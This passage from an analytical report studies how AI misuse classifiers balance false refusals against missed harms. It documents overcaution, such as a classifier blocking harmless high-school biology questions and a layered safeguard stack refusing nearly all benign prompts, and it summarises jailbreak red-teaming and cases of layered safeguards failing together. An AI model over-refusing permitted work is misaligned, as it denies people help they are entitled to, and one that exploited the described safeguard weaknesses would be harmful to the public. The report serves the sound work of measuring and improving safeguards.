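That cost ratio could mean $10 for a false refusal and $1 million for a missed harm. C_M is the expected damage from one more answer, and most answers cause no harm, so $1 million is plausible even for help with a biological weapon. An answer that added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster would have an expected cost of $1 million.

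A request at the cut-off is still 99.999% likely to be innocent. To block only requests that are more likely to be harmful than not, a developer would have to set the cut-off at a likelihood ratio of about a million, which would let nearly every request through.

The cut-off changes in proportion to the loss from each kind of error. Harm counts only if the answer adds to what an attacker could do without it, and some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two known attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A degraded answer is usually less dangerous, but the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

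How much harm a false refusal does depends on what the user gets instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing firm Vals AI ran Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions and let the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable's classifiers blocked. The combined score was 93%, compared with 56% when Vals AI counted the blocked questions as failures. For exam questions like these, sending the user to a weaker model removed most of the harm of a refusal. That makes C_R smaller and justifies a lower cut-off than an outright refusal would. It would help much less if a researcher's work were too hard for the weaker model.

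### Why nearly every blocked request is innocent

Suppose that 100 of 100 million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly refusing 0.1% of the rest. It blocks 90 harmful requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. At the costs above, the false refusals cost $1 million and the correct blocks prevent $90 million of expected harm, so the classifier is well worth having even though 99.9% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

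A single block is therefore weak evidence that the user is an attacker. Repeated blocks are better evidence, but only if a legitimate user's blocks are independent. If one user in a million is an attacker, a user with two independent blocks has about a 45% chance of being one. A virologist's blocks aren't independent, because the words that triggered the classifier once will appear in later questions too. A developer that bans accounts after several blocks could therefore ban mostly virologists, unless someone reviews what they were asking.

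### When one classifier cannot meet both limits

A classifier scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold. In a simple model, the scores of legitimate requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful requests follow the same curve shifted to a mean of d. The larger d is, the better the classifier distinguishes the two. The table uses d = 4, with the costs and the 100 million requests from the examples above.

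| Threshold | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0% | 100% | $100 million |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 18% | $19 million |
| **2.58** | **0.5%** | **7.7%** | **$13 million** |
| 1.67 | 4.7% | 1% | $48 million |
| Block everything | 100% | 0% | $1,000 million |

The threshold in bold is the one where the likelihood ratio is 10, as the blocking rule requires, and it has the lowest cost.

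Suppose a regulator allows 0.1% false refusals and 1% missed harm. No row of the table meets both limits, and no threshold between the rows would either. The limits correspond to reliability indexes of 3.09 and 2.33, and a classifier can meet both only if d is at least their sum, 5.42. With a d of 4, the developer has to build a better classifier, restrict what the product does, or ask the regulator to relax one of the limits. Someone who picks the two limits separately can easily ask for a classifier that nobody knows how to build, even if each limit sounds reasonable.

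Attackers make both limits harder to meet by rewriting harmful requests to look legitimate, which reduces d. A classifier that meets both limits on plainly worded requests can fail badly on disguised ones.

The model also helps show whether a classifier has improved or only its threshold has moved. SecureBio's error rates for OpenAI's two models imply a separation of about 2.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra, so on that test OpenAI seems to have made its safeguards stricter without making them better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. These estimates are rough, and real scores may not follow the bell curves the model assumes.

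### Fixing the refusal budget first

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described the clearest published case of a safeguard designed around a limit on refusals. Anthropic's 2025 system had refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computing needs by 23%, which limited its use. To compare classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set each one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In the two-stage system, this setting applied only to the second stage.

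| System | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses per million attack queries | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for the comparison | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100 |
| One classifier that follows the whole exchange | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two such classifiers in a row | 0.036% | 8.8 | 28 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5 |

A weakness counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last figure in that column is based on a single weakness in about 198,000 attempts, so the final system's lead over the two in the middle could be luck, though its cost advantage is much clearer.

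Most of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% can't be due to the new design. The older design's rate was only 0.073% when Anthropic rebuilt it for the comparison, perhaps because the threshold, the traffic or the training had changed. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

The 0.05% figure was measured on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 starting December 1, 2025, and is not a limit Anthropic had promised to keep. Setting a limit on one set of conversations also doesn't guarantee the same rate on another. Classifiers set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of what Anthropic's users sent, but the rate could have been above 0.1% on a service with more scientists.

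The final system is stronger partly because it better separates harmful traffic from harmless traffic. It scores the main model's internal activations with a linear probe, a weighted sum that takes almost no compute, and sends the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. It then averages the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the combination missed fewer attacks than either did alone, with every system set to the same 0.1% refusal rate.

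If developers fix the rate of false refusals, the amount of harm they miss depends on how well the classifier performs. Paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in a row, but expert red-teamers outside the paid programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. That version stayed within its limit on false refusals but would have failed any target that allowed no universal jailbreaks.

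### Fable 5's safety margin

With Fable 5, Anthropic worked in the opposite order, first deciding which harms it would not risk and then accepting the refusals that followed. It made the safety margin on its cybersecurity classifier much larger than at any earlier launch and blocked almost all of biology.

Estimates of how often users met these blocks vary with who measured them and what they counted. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reports that Anthropic's early data showed a switch to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects rates found by independent testers, and *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test from June 2026, reports another.

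| Who counted | What they counted | Share blocked or diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All sessions | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its general index | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | about 35% |
| The pseudonymous tester | 120 harmless exam questions | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

All of these figures appear to be correct, but only the last shows what a biologist would have experienced. The first is a rate per session, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, which is a rate per request. If each session had 20 requests, a rate of 0.05% per request would affect about 1% of sessions.

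Near-total blocking could be rational under the blocking rule, because biology requests probably include a larger share of harmful ones than requests in general. If one in 10,000 is harmful and the two kinds of error are weighted as before, the cut-off falls from 10 to 0.1. A request then gets through only if its pattern is at least ten times as common among legitimate requests as among harmful ones. Anthropic describes its margin similarly, saying that a request has to look very clearly safe.

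Legitimate biology requests are also hard to separate from harmful ones. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against. If such overlaps reduce d from 4 to 2, a cut-off of 0.1 means refusing 56% of legitimate biology requests and missing 1.6% of harmful ones. Those inputs are guesses, but they show that refusing most legitimate requests in a field need not be a mistake if the developer is right about the harm. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere, and it cited American intelligence agencies' belief that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes.

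For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which biology content the classifier should block, took comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 became more likely to interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms and help doctors with clinical tasks. It still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

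Anthropic has described the resulting 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it described the figure as the fall in all biology-related diversions across its products. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description is much narrower, and a reduction in diversions of those requests would not help a virologist.

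Anthropic published no miss rate with the 85% figure, so missed harm could have risen a great deal or not at all. In the example with a d of 2, cutting false refusals by 85% takes them from 56% to about 8%. If Anthropic had only moved the threshold, missed harm would have risen from 1.6% to 27%. If it had raised the separation from 2 to about 3.5, missed harm would have stayed at 1.6%. Anthropic's account of the retraining suggests that the separation improved.

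### Which refusals count as false

A developer has to define which requests are legitimate before it can set a limit on false refusals, and its own rules are a poor guide. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
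| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until it can better restrict access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow, and treat any block as an error |

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. If Fable 5 refuses an authorised tester, that is a false refusal in the ordinary sense, even though the classifier did what Anthropic wanted. A developer that counts a refusal as false only when it departs from the developer's own rules can reduce its false refusal rate by prohibiting more. Anthropic also acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of what it prohibits, such as techniques for evading detection.

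Relaxing the rules also affects the figures. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in its coding tool. It also described the change as 60% fewer false positives, and said that part of it came from a decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities. That decision helps defenders, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. An outsider could separate the effect of that decision from any gain in accuracy by running both versions on the same set of requests that working security staff had judged legitimate.

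Users also need to know when a safeguard has intervened. They can't report or count refusals they don't know about, so they can't check a declared limit if the safeguards are hidden. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against helping users develop advanced language models. After researchers criticized this, Anthropic told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff", and said it would make the safeguards visible.

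Fable 5.2, the current version in December 2026, has similar safeguards. Anthropic's help page for all three versions, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, tells people doing routine security work to expect "high fallback rates" but gives no number. A large fraction of dual-use biology requests still goes to a weaker model. The classifiers read files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's own words, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, so one false alarm can affect many answers, but a per-request rate would count it only once.

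The same page shows that Anthropic compares its false positive rates by subject. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer, including those flagged by its biology classifier, but not for others. It says it charges in the subjects with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It must have estimated the rates to know which are lowest, so publishing one for each subject would take little further work.

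### What an average hides

A safeguard with a low overall refusal rate can still refuse much of what one group asks. Suppose it refuses 0.05% of all requests, and professional biologists send one request in 1,000. If all the refusals fall on the biologists, the safeguard refuses half of their requests and none of anyone else's.

The pseudonymous test of Fable 5 found this kind of concentration. The tester gave the model 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, 8 of 15 in medicine, 9 of 15 in chemistry, 11 of 15 in virology and all 15 in high-school biology. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was small and covered the classifier at only one point in time, and Anthropic has since retrained it. The overall block rate of 36% means very little, since a different choice of subjects could have produced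 almost any figure. But the differences between subjects are too large to dismiss, and caution alone does not explain why the classifier blocked high-school biology questions, including one about giraffes and natural selection, more often than virology questions.

That test found no blocks on computer security questions, while Vals AI reported a block rate of nearly 100% for cybersecurity. The exam questions test knowledge, whereas Vals AI may have asked the model to do practical work. If so, even a rate for "security staff" would be too broad, because someone investigating a break-in would be blocked far more often than someone studying for a certificate.

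Vals AI's average score also hid a large effect of refusals on one set of questions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, counting every refusal as a failure lowered Fable 5's overall result by only 0.2 percentage points, from 75.1% to 74.9%, but moved the model from 2nd place to 94th on the graduate science questions.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did, even when both were set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. A limit based on general conversation can't capture this difference, because few such conversations are about protein chemistry.

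A developer could set a separate limit on false refusals for each group of users, much as an engineer checks each floor of a building for excessive sagging and would not excuse a bad one because the average was good. The limits might be 0.1% for ordinary requests, 1% for health questions and school biology, and 5% for defensive security work. These numbers are invented, and the blocking rule would justify different ones for errors with different consequences. With separate limits, good results on ordinary requests, by far the largest group, could no longer make up for bad results in the others.

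Where a group's legitimate requests look like harmful ones, a strict limit on refusals for that group forces the developer to miss more harm. With a d of 2, refusing only 5% of legitimate research biology requests would mean missing about 36% of harmful requests. No developer should accept that miss rate for biological weapons merely to be fair to biologists, so developers can't set a group limit this strict until they have a better classifier or better information about who is asking.

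### Verified access

Checking who a user is changes π, the share of harmful requests, and so changes the rule. In the example below, verification reduces the harmful share of research biology requests from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The classifier stays the same, with a d of 2.

| Users | Cut-off for L | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests missed | Missed harms per 100 million requests |
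|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 0.1 | 56% | 1.6% | 157 |
| Verified | 10 | 1.6% | 56% | 56 |
| Verified, each missed harm ten times as costly | 1 | 16% | 16% | 16 |

The classifier misses more than half of the harmful requests from verified users, yet fewer get through in total because these users make so few. This arrangement is better for both biologists and the public, and a limit on missed harms per year would allow it, whereas a single miss rate for all users would not.

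The last row accounts for the fact that verification selects people with laboratories and training. A trained biologist who intends harm can do more with an answer than a novice can. If that makes each missed harmful request ten times as damaging, the developer still has to refuse 16% of legitimate requests. The case for verified access therefore depends on whether it reduces the share of harmful users by more than it raises the damage each of them could do. A stolen account or a malicious employee would weaken the case further.

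Anthropic runs two programmes of this kind. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development. All other safeguards stay in place, so a verified biologist gets no extra access for cybersecurity work. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September. The Cyber Verification Program does the same for defensive security work, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newer Mythos 5.2 among the models that programme covers.

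OpenAI has a comparable scheme. It acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. It offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have service agreements with it, after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls.

These programmes can also make both kinds of error: they can admit someone dangerous, and they can turn away or never reach someone legitimate. A university laboratory with a compliance office will find it easier to qualify for OpenAI's scheme than a two-person company or a scientist at an institution with no contract. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, though Anthropic said it was working to extend access abroad. A virologist in Nairobi would at that time have faced Fable's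 ordinary refusals whatever her credentials.

She might also have stopped asking. When researchers give up on a model, its measured refusal rate falls even though nobody is better served. A developer that declares a limit for biologists should therefore check whether it meets that limit on a fixed set of legitimate research questions. It should also report how many people applied for verified access, how many it admitted and how long they waited.

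## Testing whether a small failure probability has been met

A developer that declares a limit on missed harm or false refusals has to show that its safeguard stays within that limit. The simplest evidence is a test with no failures. The strength of this evidence depends on how many trials the developer ran and whether they were independent.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a safeguard fails in a share p of trials, and one trial does not affect another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

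p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

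FAR.AI's $14,000 minimum for the models it could not break is a bound of this kind, expressed in dollars.

The hypothetical target is at most a 1 in 20 chance that a two-person team finds a universal jailbreak in four weeks. Showing that this target has been met would require 59 such teams to try and all fail. That is 472 person-weeks, or about nine person-years, which a large developer or a government could fund. Showing that the chance is at most 1 in 1,000 would take about 6,000 people.

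A good safeguard can fail a test that allows no failures. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the target of 1 in 10,000, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the target. A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a good safeguard. With 105,000 trials and at most five failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1 in 10,000, and a safeguard with a rate 3.3 times lower than the target passes 90% of the time. The developer has to fix the number of trials and allowed failures in advance, because otherwise it could keep testing until the safeguard passed.

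In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) applied the zero-failure bound to false refusals. Their program screens plans for editing human genomes, and it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. The upper bound on its false refusal rate is 1.03%, slightly above a 1% ceiling but within the 3% limit they were prepared to tolerate.

Eleven more clean plans would have brought the bound below 1%, but they would have added almost no evidence if they resembled the others, since 280 of the 288 plans came from one template and differed only in the name of the gene. Ali and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation, counting only their three templates as independent trials, and the bound rose to 63.2%. The first calculation treats a new gene name as being as informative as a new kind of plan, while the second treats it as adding nothing. The correct bound is probably in between, but the range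 is too wide to settle whether the program meets a 3% limit. Outside the 288 plans, they also found and corrected two wording problems that caused false refusals.

If a developer tests for missed harm by rewording 100 harmful requests 300 times each, the 30,000 trials may give little more information than 100 would. False refusals are easier to test properly because a developer can draw a random sample of real requests and have people judge the ones it blocked, but it can't sample attacks that haven't been invented yet.

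### How much red-team counts can show

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of Anthropic's classifiers by the number of serious weaknesses found per attack query. The counts of weaknesses were small, so they would vary a good deal by chance even if the queries were independent. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the following ranges.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Attack queries | 95% range per million queries |
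|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 10 to 32 |
| One classifier that follows the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 1 to 32 |
| Two such classifiers in a row | 5 | 569,000 | 3 to 21 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.1 to 28 |

The ranges all overlap. The single classifier had less than half the older design's rate, but if the two were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about a quarter of the time. For the final system, it would do so about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for reading questions and answers together, which all three newer systems do. Combined, they had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, compared with the older design's 13 in 695,000. Chance would produce a gap that large slightly less than 5% of the time.

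Even these calculations assume that red-team queries are random and independent, which they are not. An attacker who finds a promising trick sends many variations of it, so thousands of queries may test only one idea. If the 13 weaknesses came from only five underlying tricks (a hypothetical figure), the top of the range would be about seven times the bottom instead of three times.

The campaigns also differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones, and replaced four of the eight target questions. It also gave attackers practice questions with marking schemes. Better-equipped attackers should make the newer systems look weaker than they are. The new questions could have shifted the results either way.

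Even the number of queries depends partly on definition. Cunningham and colleagues sensibly counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the programme for something else. But a stricter classifier would push more users over the 5% line, which would add queries to the count and lower the apparent rate of weaknesses. Measuring by time gives a different ranking. Attackers took 33 hours on average to find a serious weakness in the two-classifier system, less than for the single classifier, although the two had almost the same rate per query.

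A large gap between these counts is a good reason to prefer one design to another. But the counts can't show that a safeguard fails less than once in 100,000 attacks, because nobody has defined a population of attacks from which the queries are a sample.

### Why testing alone cannot reach very small numbers

Showing that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure. A thousand test aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to fly that many hours.

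Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered running several independently written programs in parallel, so that if one failed, another could still work. They concluded that engineers would then have to show that the programs rarely fail together, which would take as much testing as before.

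In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what an observer should believe after a clean run. For someone who starts with no other evidence, the chance that a system which has survived t trials will survive another s is roughly

t/(t + s)

After 30,000 clean trials, the chance of getting through the next 30,000 without a failure is therefore only about one half, and the chance of getting through the next million is about 3%. A clean test gives confidence about no more uses than it had trials, and a popular AI model can exceed that number within hours.

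Engineers who need to demonstrate smaller failure probabilities combine testing with other evidence. They measure how often individual parts fail, calculate the rate for the whole system, and draw on experience with similar designs. Suppose past experience makes it 90% likely that a safeguard fails once in 100,000 trials and 10% likely that it fails once in 1,000 (invented figures). After 3,000 clean trials, the chance that it has the higher failure rate falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The clean trials alone would only rule out rates above 1 in 1,000. But nearly all of the extra confidence comes from the initial 90%, and AI developers have little basis for such a figure when the model, the safeguard and the attacks have all changed since the last release.

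The remaining method is conservative design. Engineers sometimes load a new bridge with more weight than they expect it to carry, because a bridge that holds 60 tonnes will also hold 40. A developer can similarly test against a stronger attacker than the one in its target, for example by giving red-teamers accounts it never bans and a full description of the classifiers. If these red-teamers fail, the developer can reasonably expect weaker attackers to fail more often. This is probably the most useful of these methods for AI safeguards, although it doesn't quantify how much more often weaker attackers would fail.

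### Extrapolating from near failures

A developer can get more information from each trial by recording how close it came to failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request refused once may have a small chance of success on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the size of that chance for each request they tested to predict failures in a much larger set of requests.

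One method is to estimate the chance p that each test request draws out a harmful answer, convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. If the tail of the score distribution has a common shape called Gumbel, these scores lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts how likely the most dangerous request in a larger set is to draw out a harmful answer.

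The risk can grow quickly as the number of requests increases. Suppose the worst request in 100 succeeds once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Tenfold more requests have shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks the remaining exponent by a third.

| Number of requests | Chance of success for the worst one |
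|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer that tested only 1,000 requests, once each, would probably see no failures and have no reason to expect the last row.

Jones and colleagues had another model generate requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then tried the method on those requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer took a lot of computation. They never forecast for a set of requests more than a thousand times larger than the test set. They also assumed that future requests would come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers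 would not adapt.

The forecast can fail when the tail has a different shape. In a later test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real prompts marked as toxic in a chatbot dataset and measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one case that they chose for its large error.

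They trace such errors to two causes. The tail may curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare kind of request that causes the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. Changing how the line is fitted cannot fix the second problem, because the test data contain no information about the missing prompts.

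Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the forecast line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, and the worst-case risk fell too. The idea is promising, but a developer would still have to show that the forecast worked for kinds of attack absent from training.

Other methods estimate how often rare failures occur by making them more frequent. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then correct for the change. Suppose the altered model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each harmful answer. Each one counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so 250 harmful answers in 500 samples give an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000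 for the original model. In their experiments, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about that size.

Angell and colleagues' results also show that trying each request only once can be misleading. One version of Meta's Llama model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they asked each one once, but to 74% when they asked each one 10,000 times. Rewording mattered just as much. One question about spreading xenophobia had about a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, while a paraphrase had about a 1 in 5 chance. They predicted the worst case among unseen paraphrases well, but they split the paraphrases at random, so the test set would have included other wordings of nearly every question. This made the task much easier than predicting the results of a new kind of attack.

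Structural engineers estimate small failure probabilities with a method called subset simulation. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, adapted it to language models. They start with random prompts, keep the fraction that produce the worst answers, generate new prompts close to those, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach events with a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 prompts and no access to the model's internals. They measured excessively long or repetitive answers rather than dangerous ones, and they warn that their probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, not to real use.

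Estimation methods can also disagree widely when failures are very rare. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), searching for inputs that trigger the rarest failures often finds none, which gives an estimate of zero, while methods based on a model's activations tend to overestimate. A developer that could choose its method after seeing the results could therefore pick the estimate that suits it.

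These techniques are most useful for comparing versions of a safeguard on a fixed set of inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which concentrates its sampling on inputs likely to cause errors, finds up to a 2.4-fold difference in failure rates among models that are all more than 99.9% accurate and would have looked nearly equal on an ordinary test. But a misuse target concerns inputs that an attacker picks because they work, so a precise estimate on other inputs does not give the attacker's chance of success.

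### Multiplying the miss rates of layers

Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates is a tempting shortcut, because a few hundred trials on each of three layers could then support a limit of one in a million. But the product is right only if the layers fail independently. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of attacks that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With no correlation, two layers that each miss 1 in 1,000 together miss 1 in a million. With a ρ of just 0.1, they miss about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many. The rarer the failures, the more a slight correlation matters and the harder it is to measure, since a tester has to see both layers fail together to detect it. Butler and Finelli's objection to parallel programs therefore applies to layered safeguards as well.

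Developers often assume that different kinds of safeguards make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this assumption with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. The safeguards included text filters, two probes that read the model's activations, an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a guard model trained to recognise them. An automated attack tried 100 harmful requests against each safeguard alone and against all seven together, with three repeats.

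The guard model stopped nearly everything in this attack, so the results without it show more about how layers combine.

| Way of estimating how many attacks pass six layers | Share that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six layers' separate miss rates | 14% |
| Count the requests on which every layer failed when attacked alone | 47% |
| Attack the assembled stack | 57% |

The 14% is the product of the rates that Alotaibi and Ahmed report. It is too low by a factor of four, mainly because some harmful requests are much easier to get answered than others, whichever layer is in the way. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that this accounts for 71% of the overlap between the layers' failures. They found no pair of layers whose failures agreed clearly more than the results of two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Choosing layers that look technically different would therefore not have solved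 the problem.

The rise from 47% to 57% is harder to explain. Some layers change the prompt or the model's answer, which affects what later layers receive, so a stack can behave differently from its parts. The best single layer without the guard model let through 65%, so all six together improved on it by only about 7 percentage points. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone.

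Adding layers also caused more refusals of harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 harmless prompts, of which Vicuna refused 8 with no safeguards. When they tested the seven layers separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one layer. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had refused. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398.

With Llama-2, a model that refuses more readily, the seven layers stopped all 300 attacks. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1% on the failure probability, but the 300 attacks were three repeats of the same 100 requests, so the true bound is higher. The stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts, so a developer that reported only the attack results would have made a useless system look successful.

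These are small, old models, and most of the layers were weak against this attack, so the percentages don't apply to safeguards on current frontier models. Combining layers can help, as it did with Anthropic's probe and classifier, but a developer can claim only the failure rate it measures on the assembled system. Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that their method works only when layers fail fairly often, so the overlap is hardest to measure for the strong safeguards that matter most.

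### Errors in grading

When a test involves thousands of answers, another AI model usually classifies each one as harmful or not. That model's error rate may be far higher than the failure rate the developer wants to establish.

Suppose a safeguard fails once in 10,000 trials and the grader marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful. In 30,000 trials, the grader would flag about 30 harmless answers along with the 3 harmful ones. The developer can have people recheck all 33. Harmful answers that the grader misses are a bigger problem, because finding them would mean rechecking the nearly 30,000 answers it didn't flag.

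If the grader catches only a share s of harmful answers, the zero-failure bound becomes 3/(s × n). Alotaibi and Ahmed had one person, an author of the study, label 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader had caught 69% of the answers this person considered harmful. Most of the sample was deliberately difficult, so the grader would probably do better on typical answers. At 69%, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 43,000 clean trials instead of 30,000. A developer can estimate s by running the grader on answers that experts already know to be harmful, although answers that attackers have disguised may be harder to recognise.

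Graders are also inconsistent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their grader the same text twice, in 4.7% of cases it changed its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader considered 167 of those harmful. Counting the unjudged answers as safe would have lowered the measured success rate of the main attack by 7 to 9 percentage points for most layers. Ali and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked language models to screen protein sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a verdict on 82 of 100 harmless sequences but only 29 of 100 stand-ins for toxins. Because verdicts are most often missing for harmful material, developers who publish a failure rate should state how they counted missing verdicts.

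### When a result expires

A test result applies only to one version of the model and its safeguards, and to one set of attacks. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack let through 3% of attacks from their main automated search. The same guard model, unchanged, let through 19% of attacks from an attacker model that rewrote its own requests, although that attacker made only about a thirtieth as many attempts.

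Changes to the product can invalidate a result too. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that ordinary software bugs could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. A test of the classifier alone would not reveal such a bug, and a routine update could introduce one after the whole product has passed a test.

When a system changes after testing, developers need a rule for how much the earlier results still count. They can easily rerun recorded attacks on every new version, but this only shows whether known weaknesses have returned, not whether new ones have appeared. After a small update, a developer might count each earlier trial without a failure as half a trial. Under this illustrative rule, 30,000 such trials would support an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the failure probability, instead of 1 in 10,000. After a new base model or a major new method of attack, it would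 be safer not to count the earlier trials at all.

Testing is harder when developers repair weaknesses quickly. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains its models every 24 hours on newly found attacks. This protects users better than leaving known weaknesses unfixed, but 59 teams that each need four weeks could not finish testing a version that lasts one day. The developer would have to run the attacks against the service as it changes and state its target for the service over those four weeks, including the time repairs take.

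## Auditing a declared target after release

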